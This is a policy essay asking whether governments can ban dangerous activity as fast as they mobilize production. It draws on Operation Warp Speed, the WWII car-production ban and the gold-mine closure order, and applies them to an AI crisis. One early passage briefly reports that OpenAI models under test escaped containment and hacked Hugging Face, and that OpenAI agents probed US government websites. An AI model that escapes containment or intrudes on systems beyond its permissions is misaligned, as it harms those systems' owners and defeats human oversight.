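# Can governments stop dangerous private activity as fast as they can build? Crisis precedents and AI

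## What is the argument, and what counts as fast?

Governments have a reputation for being slow in normal times and fast in an emergency. In the United States, the reputation for speed owes much to the conversion of industry to war production in the Second World War and to Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that helped bring Covid-19 vaccines to the public in about a year. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a crisis now cite such precedents to predict how the state would respond. They claim that officials neglect a danger while it looks distant, then do in weeks what they had put off for years once the danger is obvious.

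Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose AI hedge fund Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion, bases the claim on the US response to Covid. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he recalls that New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows in early 2020, when the epidemic's growth was already visible. Within a few more weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, over a tenth of GDP. He calls the response "late, crude, blunt" and expects the government to respond to AI in the same way. He forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 fear will take hold in Washington, the leading companies will merge more or less voluntarily into a government-led project, and Congress will pay for chips and power on the scale of its pandemic spending.

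In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same months. Krakovna concludes that gradual progress in AI may be little safer than a sudden jump unless institutions improve. Many people hope that gradual progress would give institutions time to learn from early failures, act on warning signs and agree that a problem exists, but Covid offered all of these chances too. Governments had the experience of SARS, but its lessons did not carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing, and most did not use it. As late as March, people were still calling the disease "just like the flu". A later comment under the post adds that Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant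 to avoid cancelling Christmas, but that governments reacted faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner grants that the government was late but is impressed by how fast it moved once the country took fright. Krakovna puts more weight on the weeks before that, though she does not deny that the government moved in the end. Neither account separates the business closures that state and local officials ordered in March 2020 from the money Congress spent that month. Only the closures stopped private activity, and a government that is good at one kind of action is not necessarily good at the other.

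### Building and stopping

Mobilization here means government action that gets more of something made or done, through money, contracts, guarantees, priority orders or waived rules. Prohibition means government action that gets a private party to stop, pause or limit something it was lawfully doing; "a stop" and "a ban" mean the same thing. Either kind of action can be voluntary, where the private party agrees to it, usually for payment, or coercive, where the party has to comply with an order, which gives four cases.

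| | Consent | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilization | A vaccine contract: the government promises to buy doses and a drug company signs. | A forced production order: under the Defense Production Act, a factory must fill the government's order ahead of its other customers'. |
| Prohibition | A paid shutdown: the government pays the owner of a coal plant to close it early. | An uncompensated ban: the government orders a product off the market and pays its maker nothing. |

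People who worry that a state good at vaccine contracts might be bad at bans are comparing opposite corners of this table. The two differ both in whether the government wants something built or stopped and in whether it pays for agreement or compels. If the ban is slower, the reason could be that stopping is hard, or that the people affected neither agreed to it nor were paid. Forced production and paid shutdowns help separate these explanations. If forced production is also slow and contentious, the problem would be coercion. If paid shutdowns happen quickly, a government with enough money could buy some of the stops it needs.

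### What there would be to stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer trains it in large data centers, using a long computation that gradually adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. This is why Aschenbrenner describes stealing a future system's weights as stealing a literal copy of it. After training, the developer serves the model, which means running it day to day on its machines so that customers can use it over the internet.

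Stopping a model's training is different from stopping its use, and both happened in 2026. On a Friday evening in June, the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that the company Anthropic was serving (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #173*). This was a coercive prohibition. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused the training of its latest models after its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts this as the company's second halt in three months. In July, OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The White House's publicly reported reaction that week was to monitor the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring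 after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI was still training more slowly in August while it overhauled its systems (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*). When reporters asked President Trump about AI dangers in September, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The table leaves out OpenAI's pauses because no government ordered or paid for them.

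The distinction between stopping development and stopping service also affects how many people a ban would touch. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could end the development of more capable AI and leave today's chatbots running, so that most people would hardly notice. If governments instead stopped a developer from serving a model, customers would lose the product at once, but the developer could keep building its successor. Neither measure would recall model weights that someone has already published or stolen.

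### The argument in four steps

The case against reading too much into the famous precedents runs as follows.

1. The famous precedents for fast government action are mobilizations.
2. Prohibition differs from mobilization in ways that affect speed.
3. An AI crisis would mainly demand prohibition.
4. So the precedents are weak evidence that a government would respond to an AI crisis in time.

Much of the writing about Operation Warp Speed fits the first premise. D'Souza and Snyder's *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* puts the program's cost at roughly $18 billion and condenses its lessons into spending prodigiously and spending effectively. The economist Sebastien Laye invoked the program in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) to argue that the government should help build an automated AI researcher within a year.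 The shutdown of 2020 fits the premise less well, because it was a stop that came within weeks, and Aschenbrenner uses it as a precedent. Whether the premise holds depends on what made Operation Warp Speed fast and on how much of the wartime production effort consisted of prohibitions.

Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks. An official can draft an order to stop in an afternoon, while a vaccine plant takes far longer to build. If stopping is still slower, the delay must come from reaching the decision or from enforcing it against companies that lose by it. Nate Soares (2022) gives a discouraging example in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. Gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, has few defenders with money at stake, and governments often pay for it themselves. Yet by October 2022, after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of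 people, the world was nowhere near banning it. Soares expects AI to be much harder to stop, because companies have enormous commercial interests in going ahead.

Readers of that post pushed back. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Covid is a single case and that a government can fail at one task while managing a harder one. Kaj Sotala recalled that Anders Sandberg's research on successful bans found things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, as with human cloning or the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer and had ready substitutes. This explains some successes but offers little hope of banning a product with a huge market. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* also found in 2023 that no federal or state body had clear authority to order such a moratorium. Testing the premise therefore requires examining why stopping might be harder, how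 fast governments have stopped lawful business in the past, and how courts treat emergency bans.

Some people inside the industry accept something like premise 3. In 2026 about a thousand AI employees signed a letter asking government to slow AI down, which, as The AI Daily Brief reported, drew the retort that the signatories could just stop. The test of this premise is whether an AI crisis would call for stopping, building or both, since it might also require building better defenses. Governments also may not do what a crisis calls for. Another reply to Soares recalls that when physicists raised the alarm about an atomic bomb, Western governments paid attention and responded by building one. A state that reacts to frightening AI by racing to own it would be moving fast but making the danger worse.

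Step 4 does not predict that a government would act too late, only that vaccines and bombers are poor grounds for expecting it to act in time. Other grounds may exist. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects Washington to restrict dangerous AI, and points to the rounds of negotiation that Anthropic went through before officials accepted the release of Fable 5. Katja Grace takes the other side in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026), arguing that no one can stop AI at the precise moment they decide to, because stopping takes time. A commenter cited the controls on Fable and replied that a proper pause would need time, but that telling the big American companies to stop and settling the details later might achieve about 80 percent of it. Another commenter objected that halting public use without halting development could be worse than useless. The June 2026 order is direct evidence on this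 disagreement. Whether anyone could prepare for and carry out a fast AI stop also bears on it.

### Three clocks

The argument depends on what "fast" means, and an emergency measure can be timed in at least three ways. Warning time runs from the first serious evidence of danger to the government's order. Execution time runs from the order until it takes effect in practice. Holding time is how long the measure stays in force before the government lifts it, a court suspends it or the firms find a way around it.

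Suppose a hospital reports that workers who handle a company's solvent are losing their sight. The government bans the solvent 26 months later. Shops clear their shelves within four days, but a judge suspends the ban after three weeks. The warning time was 26 months, the execution time four days and the holding time three weeks. The official who signed the ban could truthfully say the government acted in under a week, but that would leave out the more than two years workers waited and the manufacturer's return to business within a month.

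Mobilizations and prohibitions take time at different stages. After a government signs a vaccine contract, the company still needs months to run trials and fill vials, so shortening that wait is a real achievement. A ban may take effect within hours, so quick execution is weaker evidence of an able government. The harder parts are ordering the ban early enough and keeping it in force. There is particular reason to doubt that a ban will last when it follows a scare. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could bring lasting international rules if decision-makers have prepared for it, but it also notes that the opportunity is temporary because attention moves on and interests become entrenched again.

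The claim that governments move within weeks leaves out most of the time between the first warning and the response. In Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb, Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money. For months, an American committee also ignored a British finding of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began that December, about two years after the letter. Even an obvious crisis doesn't always bring a fast response. A reply to *You (yes you) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a 2026 memo urging organizations to plan for the day AI becomes the top political issue, notes that the New Deal came three and a half years after the crash of 1929. Delays that long could do more harm with AI. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* warns that failures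 of AI agents could escalate far faster than earlier emergencies, because the systems can act with little or no human intervention.

People disagree about whether the political moment has arrived. Some readers of the checklist memo thought it had, one of them because OpenAI had stopped training, while another saw nothing yet comparable to Sputnik. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found no sign by May 21, 2026 of the mobilization that Aschenbrenner predicted. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for the project, although some of the forecast's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028. About three weeks later, the government did act against two frontier models by ordering a stop.

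## What made Operation Warp Speed fast?

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. Regulators authorized the first vaccine 210 days later. In the published version of their study, D'Souza, Snyder, Kendall Hoyt and Alec Stapp credit the program with cutting a ten-year job to ten months. Officials mostly paid companies to take risks. They used compulsion sparingly, to make sure those companies got their supplies first.

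### From the announcement to the first doses

Vaccine development had started before Operation Warp Speed did. In March and April 2020, health officials signed development agreements with Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi, and the first clinical trials had begun by the end of March. From July to October, the Defense Department signed production agreements with those three companies and with Pfizer, Novavax and AstraZeneca. The awards made up to November were worth about $12.8 billion and covered vaccine development and an initial 600 million doses, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The Food and Drug Administration authorized Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on December 11, and vaccinations began on December 14. It authorized Moderna's vaccine on December 18.

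The doses came more slowly. Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024) describes the target as 300 million doses available to the public by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes it as 300 million doses in all, with the first available by January. The companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31 and 226 million by March 29. By then, federal officials had contracted for about 1.2 billion doses, and their spending commitments had risen from roughly $13 billion at the end of 2020 to at least $20 billion. The program therefore took seven months to reach the first authorization and more than ten to reach 300 million doses.

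### How officials bought speed

The program combined seven ways of saving time, and most of them relied on consent.

| Mechanism | Did the company agree? | What it gained | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several candidates at once | Yes | Development money, except for Pfizer | Looser: most of the money bypassed normal procurement law |
| Purchases promised in advance | Yes | A buyer before the trials had finished | Same flexible contracts |
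| Factories built during trials | Yes | Federal money, or a promised buyer, for capacity that might go to waste | No change |
| Overlapping trials | Yes | Months off the schedule | Looser: FDA accepted parallel phases and shorter follow-up |
| Liability protection | No agreement needed | Safety from most lawsuits | Looser for companies, at the expense of people with injury claims |
| Military logistics | Yes | Staff, transport, faster visas | Little change |
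| Priority ratings on supplies | Vaccine companies benefited; suppliers had to comply | First place in the queue | Tighter for suppliers |

The six vaccine candidates used three platforms, meaning general technologies that a company can adapt to a new disease. Officials funded several platforms so that a flaw in one could not make the whole program fail, and D'Souza and Snyder calculate that this works better than backing the candidates most likely to succeed. This approach also justified funding messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which give the body's cells the code for a piece of the virus. No mRNA vaccine had been approved before, but both of the vaccines that FDA authorized in December were mRNA vaccines. About $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went through "other transaction agreements", a flexible kind of contract that Congress had already exempted from most procurement law.

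Officials also promised to buy doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Pfizer turned down development money and agreed to sell 100 million doses at $19.50 each, to be paid on delivery and only after FDA authorized the vaccine. Moderna, a smaller company, took $430 million for trials and other development. Under a later production contract, the government paid Moderna $12.25 a dose as the company met milestones, whether or not FDA had authorized the vaccine, and agreed to add $3 a dose if authorization came by the end of January.

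Economists call money for attempts "push" funding and money for success "pull" funding. D'Souza and Snyder illustrate the trade-off in an earlier draft with five companies whose chances of success are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and each of which must spend $1 billion to try. With pull funding alone, the company with a 10 percent chance will join only if success pays $10 billion. If every successful company gets that price, the expected bill is $15 billion, because the expected number of successes is 1.5. With push funding alone, the government covers everyone's costs for $5 billion, but companies can pad their expenses and have less reason to finish. If push funding covers 85 percent of the costs and pull funding covers the rest, the expected bill is $6.5 billion and companies still lose some money if they fail.

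The money also bought some control. The five companies that took development funding let federal officials into their plants and agreed that, if they abandoned their vaccines, they would license the technology so that another manufacturer could supply the government. Pfizer, which had taken no development money, agreed to neither. Moderna's contract also allowed the government to issue a stop-work order, after which Moderna would get no extra pay for any work it continued. This is a small example of a company agreeing to be stopped, although the only penalty for ignoring the order was financial.

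Building factories during the trials required money more than legal change. A drug company normally waits for approval before it builds large-scale capacity, because the plant is wasted if the vaccine fails. By January 2021, five of the six companies were manufacturing at commercial scale, though only two had authorization. D'Souza and Snyder cite a model in which having the program's capacity three months earlier spared the United States $390 billion in harm.

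The trials overlapped too. Companies usually study the results of one phase before paying for the next, larger one. One company told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks, instead of the usual six months, before starting phase 3, the large trial that tests whether a vaccine works. Every company that reached phase 3 started it before finishing phase 1, and at least half of the six companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. FDA also worked faster, once turning a letter into official guidance in two weeks instead of the usual year. GAO still concluded that development generally followed traditional practice, since all six companies collected early safety data from small groups before moving to large trials.

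When FDA eased its requirements, it relaxed a standing ban. Nobody may sell a new vaccine in the United States without the agency's permission, and emergency authorization requires less evidence than a full licence. The median follow-up for the first two vaccines was two months, whereas a licence application typically includes at least six months. The companies wanted the ban relaxed, so they had no reason to resist.

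A permission-first system, which keeps a product off the market until the government allows it, also makes the product easier to stop. On April 13, 2021, about six weeks after FDA authorized Janssen's vaccine, federal health agencies recommended pausing its use because of six reported cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot. This stop was unusually easy because it was a recommendation, the government itself was buying the vaccine, and two other vaccines were available, but officials were still willing to interrupt their own emergency program over so few cases.

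The companies also had legal protection. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 lets the health secretary shield the makers of emergency vaccines from most injury claims, and in early 2020 the secretary extended this protection to Covid countermeasures.

The military's help was mostly practical. Army engineers oversaw plant expansions, cargo planes carried machinery, and 16 military staff did quality control at two factories until the owners could hire their own people. The State Department sped up visas for technicians who had to install foreign equipment. In GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), contracting officials say that constant access to senior leaders cut months from the normal time for vaccine purchases. Two companies were less satisfied at first because they had to report the same information to several agencies.

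### Where would the method work again?

D'Souza and Snyder defend the program by pointing to the cost of delay. They cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the country $26 billion a day, more than their figure for the entire program. With losses that large, it makes sense to fund vaccines that may fail and to loosen the usual checks against waste and fraud. They admit that even cutting red tape has a downside, because the FDA moved Covid vaccines to the front of the line and other drugs presumably had to wait.

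They recommend the full method for large, urgent problems whose harm spills over onto other people, such as wars, pandemics and global warming. Alzheimer's disease does not qualify, despite its enormous burden, because it is not contagious and researchers do not yet understand it well enough to specify the product they want. They would still fund several approaches to Alzheimer's at once and combine push and pull funding.

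D'Souza and Snyder's comparison with Covid testing suggests that money alone was not enough. The testing program had $1.5 billion, all of it push funding, and backed many technologies at once. It helped bring more than 840 million tests to market. Yet home tests arrived later and in smaller numbers than in some other countries, and D'Souza and Snyder mainly blame regulators, who eased the rules less than they had for vaccines. The vaccine effort also had far more money and guaranteed purchases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation. But it does show that requiring permission first held back products that another part of the government was trying to speed up.

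The criteria of scale, speed and spillovers describe the problem but give little guidance on the remedy. Global warming meets all three, but D'Souza and Snyder's example of a climate mission in their abstract is removing carbon from the atmosphere, which involves building something. Funding parallel candidates and making advance purchases would not close a coal plant whose owner wanted to keep it running.

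### What stayed slow

The program could not solve every shortage with money. At one factory, managers waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that were typically ready to ship within a week before the pandemic. Plants that could put finished vaccine into sterile vials were scarce, and skilled staff were hard to hire. In early 2021, a fire at an American facility delayed deliveries of one raw material by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion abroad forced its production to move to another country. Sanofi postponed large-scale manufacturing after disappointing results in its early trials.

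The slowest part, the underlying research, was done before the program began. D'Souza and Snyder note that the program benefited from an earlier SARS epidemic and from decades of investment in mRNA. For example, the Pentagon's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology. Older research also saved time on other platforms. One company could skip a separate animal safety study because it already had more than ten for vaccines made the same way. Officials facing a danger without similar prior research could spend as freely and still have much less to accelerate.

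### The one compulsory element

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, priority ratings put government orders first. A company that receives a rated order can pass the priority down to its own suppliers, according to FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*. GAO reported that officials had rated 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020.

The priority ratings benefited the vaccine companies. One, for instance, got priority access to the lipids, bags and filters it needed. The ratings compelled the businesses that made such supplies to serve vaccine companies first, which disadvantaged their other customers. By spring 2021, federal officials were telling GAO that the ratings had begun to crowd out producers of other life-saving medicines and of the seasonal flu vaccine. The health department replied that worldwide demand was the main cause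 of the shortages. Bown and Bollyky (2021) also regard the ratings as a response to shortages rather than their cause, but add that the contracts' secrecy allowed critics abroad to blame the United States.

Some of the objections came from companies the ratings were meant to help. Janssen, whose own vaccine had a priority rating, warned that rating several vaccine makers at once could leave other medicines short of supplies and encourage stockpiling. Another vaccine company told GAO that its suppliers said the ratings disrupted production and made it harder for them to use their full capacity. A Defense Department handbook for the program's staff called the Act "not a miracle solution". But GAO relied mainly on interviews with vaccine companies and officials. It heard much less from the suppliers and displaced customers, who had the most reason to object, so its reports are weak evidence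 about whether anyone refused an order or sued.

Suppliers had limited reason to fight rated orders, since they were still paid for goods they already sold. The Act also protects companies from liability for what they do to comply, as NAAG's *The Defense Production Act and Implications for the COVID-19 Vaccine Rollout* notes. A supplier that delivers late to one customer because it had to serve the government first has a defense.

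The ratings therefore test only a mild form of coercion. They show that officials with an old statute already in place can change who gets supplies within months, while leaving the sellers in business. Outside the vaccine program, President Trump used the same Act more forcefully, to make General Motors produce ventilators and to block exports of protective equipment. The export controls did prohibit some sales, but the sellers still had eager buyers at home. These cases don't show how a company would respond to an order to withdraw its main product without compensation. The flu vaccine producers came closest to that situation because they lost supplies without agreeing to it, but nobody ordered them to stop production, as wartime officials did with some civilian manufacturers.

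## How much of wartime production was itself prohibition?

American factories stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942 and did not resume until October 1945. The government ordered the halt so that the steel, rubber, machines and workers could be used to make tanks and aircraft. It put similar limits on refrigerators, vacuum cleaners, jukeboxes and many other goods. War production is among the most cited examples of a government building fast, so these restrictions are evidence against the premise that the famous precedents are simply mobilizations.

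The build-up needed few bans at first. According to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war, defense spending initially raised both arms and civilian production. During 1941 metals ran short, and arms production could grow only if officials limited civilian supplies. The economic historian Alexander Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, places the broader change from surplus to shortage in 1942. Most of the arms were produced after that, when the bans were in force.

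### A year of arguing about cars

Officials considered cutting car output a year before they banned it. On January 21, 1941, the council of the Office of Production Management (OPM), then the main agency for arms production, agreed not to recommend a general cut for the first half of the year (Civilian Production Administration, *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management*, 1946). The council asked only that defense orders for steel come first. OPM's director, William Knudsen, had been president of General Motors, and businesspeople held most of the agency's key posts. The carmakers were reluctant too. They were selling well, and according to an EBSCO history of the industry, executives feared losing civilian customers if they turned factories over to arms.

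The pressure to cut car production came from a rival agency, Leon Henderson's Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply. It was formally responsible for civilian needs, but its staff wanted fewer civilian goods and more weapons. In the summer of 1941 Henderson ordered the industry to halve its output in the new model year, to about 2.4 million cars and light trucks. Time described the order as the explosion of a long feud with Knudsen's agency, the Office of Production Management (OPM). Henderson's agency could plan how to divide scarce materials among civilian uses, but only OPM could direct industry to follow the plan, and many OPM officials did not want to use that power.

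Politics added to the delay. President Roosevelt put off several domestic questions until Congress had decided whether to keep drafted men in the army. The House voted to keep them on August 12, by 203 votes to 202. On August 28 Roosevelt moved Henderson's civilian supply work into OPM and set up a board above it to settle disputes over materials. The first binding limit on car production followed 16 days later. The War Production Board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) lists the orders that came next.

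| Date | What officials ordered |
|---|---|
| September 13, 1941 | First limits on car production |
| October 24 | Tighter limits |
| October 27 | No more bright metal trim |
| December 10 | Tighter limits again |
| December 24 | Quotas for December and January; no car to leave the dealer with more than four new tires |
| January 1, 1942 | No sales of new cars until January 15 |
| January 14 | Sales ban extended to February 2 |
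| January 20 | No car production from February 1, with no end date |

Car dealers fought the last of these steps, the sales ban. More than 400 of them met the House Small Business Committee in January, and a Chicago trade official warned that the 451 dealers in Cook County might be out of business within 30 days. The Board's list shows that the ban was already in force and due to expire on January 15, and that officials extended it. A Seton Hall University student digest of newspapers from the time says instead that the ban was due to start on January 15 and that officials postponed it to February 2 after this meeting, which would mean that lobbyists won a delay. The dealers got sympathy from the committee and, according to a Wall Street Journal headline, a plan for aid.

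Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive whom Roosevelt had just put in charge of the new War Production Board, issued the production ban. He told the companies to stop on February 1 regardless of any contracts they had signed, the United Press Association's *War Industries* reported. He could be strict because dealers already held about 450,000 unsold cars. Companies that had not finished their January quota could ask for more time. Ford's civilian lines ran until February 10, according to the National WWII Museum's *Making Automobiles Last During World War II*. *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, from a website for history teachers, says the industry finished on February 22. The order therefore took between three and five weeks to stop all production.

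The government moved faster on tires, halting sales of new ones within days of Pearl Harbor and letting them resume in January only through local rationing boards. The ban came unusually early, while shops still had stock and before Japan had taken Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, whose loss cut off 90 to 95 percent of America's natural rubber. But tire companies could not have kept supplying the public for long without rubber, so the ban mostly determined who would get the remaining tires.

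### How a limitation order worked

The car ban was a limitation ("L") order, which restricted how much companies could make of a product. The Board also issued "M" orders, which controlled raw materials, and "P" orders, which assigned priority ratings like those that helped vaccine companies in 2020.

All of these prohibitions rested on the government's power over materials. A 1940 law let the President put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. On May 31, 1941, Congress widened it so that he could allocate any scarce material as the public interest and national defense required. According to the official history, this settled whether the government could choose between jukeboxes and cooking pots as uses for aluminum. Congress did not pass a separate law for each trade. Officials had to show that a product used something the war needed, not that it was harmful.

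The order that closed the gold mines in October 1942 shows how far that power extended. The order, which the Supreme Court later printed in full, required each operator to shut down as soon as possible. After seven days, nobody could use any material or equipment to break new ore, even equipment the mine already owned, and after 60 days nobody could use any to bring ore out of the ground. Owners had to keep records for two years and open them to inspectors. An owner who faced "exceptional and unreasonable hardship" could appeal by letter.

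Anyone who willfully broke the order risked a fine or prison. The Board could also cut the offender off from every material it controlled, without waiting for a criminal trial. It wrote the same penalty into other orders (Federal Register, 1942). Losing materials was probably the greater threat to a manufacturer, since a factory without steel or copper could not make anything else either, including war goods.

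Lawyers disagreed about whether a power over materials included a power to close a business. When the mine owners sued in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, Chief Judge Jones of the Court of Claims conceded that it did not. He still thought the owners should lose, because the ban on using critical materials was valid and would have closed the mines anyway. So in practice, officials could stop almost any business that depended on scarce supplies, whether or not they had the right to order it closed.

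### How far the bans reached

The Board's list of January 1942 already covered a wide range of goods. Officials forbade copper in most civilian products on October 21, 1941, limited cellophane, cooking stoves, jukeboxes, gaming machines and vending machines in the last two months of that year, and restricted the brass in shoe eyelets in January. The order numbers give a rough idea of the pace. The car order of September 1941 was L-2, the stove order of December was L-23, and the gold-mine order of the following October was L-208. These numbers do not count trades exactly, because one trade could fall under several orders. By June 1943 the limitation orders still in force filled 14 pages of the War Production Board's *Priorities* (1943), and the Board had 12 regional and 126 district offices to help businesses deal with its rules.

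Still, most of these orders banned a product or capped its output and left the company free to make something else. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in the Supreme Court case over the gold-mine order, called it the only order of the war that by its terms forced a lawful and productive industry to shut down at severe cost. *Order L-208* (McKinney, 2018), a history of the closure, also treats the order as unique.

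Consumers gave up less than you might expect from the list of orders. In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, economic historian Hugh Rockoff (2025) reports that total consumer spending, adjusted for prices, fell from 1941 to 1942 but was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. He acknowledges that wartime prices make such figures uncertain. People could still buy books and go to nightclubs. The bans fell mainly on durable goods, such as new cars, that used the same metals and machines as weapons.

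None of these histories measures how much of the extra arms production came from the bans and how much came from new factories, longer hours and people who had been out of work. The bans must have contributed substantially, since it is hard to see how the car plants could have switched over while still making cars. But a plant barred from making cars would not have produced tanks unless someone had also ordered them and paid for new tools.

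### Did war contracts buy compliance?

A defender of the argument can reply that these stops were easy because the government bought the capacity it had idled and became a bigger customer than the one carmakers had lost. If that explains why they complied, the car ban is weak evidence of how a company would respond if it lost its main product and got nothing in return.

The carmakers' behavior fits this reply fairly well. They had been making both cars and weapons for two years before Pearl Harbor, and the National WWII Museum describes full entry into the war as in some ways a relief to them, because they no longer had to do both. They already had war orders when they were resisting cuts in 1941, but those orders were too small to fill their factories. Pearl Harbor brought larger contracts and changed the country's mood at the same time, so we cannot tell from their case which change made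 them give way.

Dealers are a better test because the Army had no use for showrooms. The country's 44,000 dealers could sell the stockpile of 520,000 cars only to buyers with permits, such as doctors, police officers and farmers. By April 1944 about 30,000 cars were left, so the average dealer had sold around 11 new cars in more than two years. Repairs to old cars brought in some income. The dealers had numbers, local influence and a friendly congressional committee, but the ban still took effect on schedule and lasted until the end of the war. Roosevelt also asked Congress for $300 million to pay workers who lost their jobs in the conversion about 60 percent of their wages for up to six months. He evidently did not expect war contracts to make up everyone's losses at once.

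### The gold mines, which got nothing

Gold miners had even less to gain. Late in 1941 a government board reported that agencies agreed labor and machinery used for gold were "largely wasted" in a war economy. Officials had already given the mines very low priority for supplies, and on March 2, 1942 they took away that priority altogether. The owners complained to Congress, and after Senate hearings in May the Board agreed to consider each mine's applications on their merits.

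By then officials had another reason to close the gold mines. Nearly all ammunition contained copper, and McKinney quotes the historian Paul Koistinen, who judged that by Pearl Harbor the copper shortage was among the main obstacles to full mobilization. Copper mines were losing workers to the draft and to better-paid jobs, and in July the government calculated that the mines needed 3,000 more. Labor officials hoped gold miners would take those jobs. The Board's mining experts doubted it and predicted that the miners would leave for aircraft plants and shipyards on the coast.

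On October 1 mine owners argued with Board officials in Washington for five hours and persuaded them that the mines should have six months to close. The War Department objected the next day. At a meeting on October 6 an Army general gave the Board's leaders what others present remembered as "almost an ultimatum". The order came out two days later and required the mines to stop all production by December 7.

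The owners and their allies continued to oppose the order. Four western legislatures asked the government to withdraw it, and in May 1943 thirty senators wrote to the Board demanding the same. The Board eased the rules for individual mines but kept the order, partly because one adviser warned that reopening the mines would tempt former gold miners to go home. It did not revoke the order until June 30, 1945. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owners no compensation.

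So the government could stop an industry without compensating it, and keep it stopped. This is the uncompensated ban in the bottom corner of the earlier table, and it weakens the claim that only contracts made the wartime bans possible. The evidence has two limits. Gold mining was a small industry opposing the Army in the middle of a world war, and one officer asked a mine owner who had come to lobby, "Don't you want to win the war?" The mines were also short of supplies and workers before the order arrived, because the Board had been restricting them for months.

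The closure also failed at its main purpose, which was to move gold miners into mines for copper and other strategic metals. Officials could stop gold mining in 60 days, but they could not make the miners take those jobs. Just before the order, officials estimated that it would free 3,270 men, 600 of them with the skills the copper mines needed most. Later counts of the gold miners who moved to strategic-metal mines ranged from 497 to 1,156, and McKinney thinks that perhaps no more than 100 stayed for over a year. The Board's own evaluation concluded that the gains were small compared with the hardship.

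The wartime bans also had an easier task than a ban on something dangerous would have. They were meant to free materials and labor, so they could succeed without stopping all production. The gold order exempted small mines, and if carmakers built a few thousand extra cars in February, the Army lost only a little steel. When one company can do great harm by continuing, a ban that stops nearly everyone may not be enough.

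### Slow to build, quick to stop

The weapons themselves took much longer. According to Field, by Pearl Harbor, 27 months after war broke out in Europe, the United States had spent barely 5 percent of what it would spend on defense between 1940 and the end of the war. It had completed one in twelve of the more than 300,000 aircraft it would build, and few of the largest ones. The Army and Navy had badly underestimated what they would need. The prewar plan for a four-million-man army allowed for 25,000 tons of copper over two years, but by August 1941 officials put the military requirement at nearly a million tons. Many in industry and government also worried about building plants that would stand empty after the war.

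Historians disagree about how well the country mobilized its economy once it was at war. Field puts the peak of mobilization in November 1943 and finds it hard to see how anyone could have started faster in 1942. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the wartime economy, says that output could have been higher. Field also argues that manufacturing became less productive during the war because factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products and ran short of materials. Rockoff credits hard work and a great deal of money rather than a miracle.

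| | Warning time | Execution time | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on making cars | 12 months from the council's first discussion; 6 weeks from Pearl Harbor | 3 to 5 weeks | About 3 years 8 months |
| Closing the gold mines | Roughly a year from the judgment that gold was a waste; 10 months from Pearl Harbor | 1 week for new ore, 60 days for all production | Almost 2 years 9 months |
| Building arms | 27 months from the start of the war in Europe to Pearl Harbor, with about 5 percent of the spending done | 23 months from Pearl Harbor to the peak | To about the end of the war |

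Warning times depend on when one starts counting, and for cars an earlier start would be easy to defend. But on any count, the government took far longer to decide on the car ban than to carry it out. The gap between cars and gold after Pearl Harbor is weak evidence that officials act sooner when they can offer contracts in exchange, because the shortage of copper miners that prompted the gold mine closure became clear to them only in the spring and summer of 1942. Once they saw it, they took about half a year to close the mines, although the country was already at war and they already had the legal power to do it.

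## Why might stopping be harder than building?

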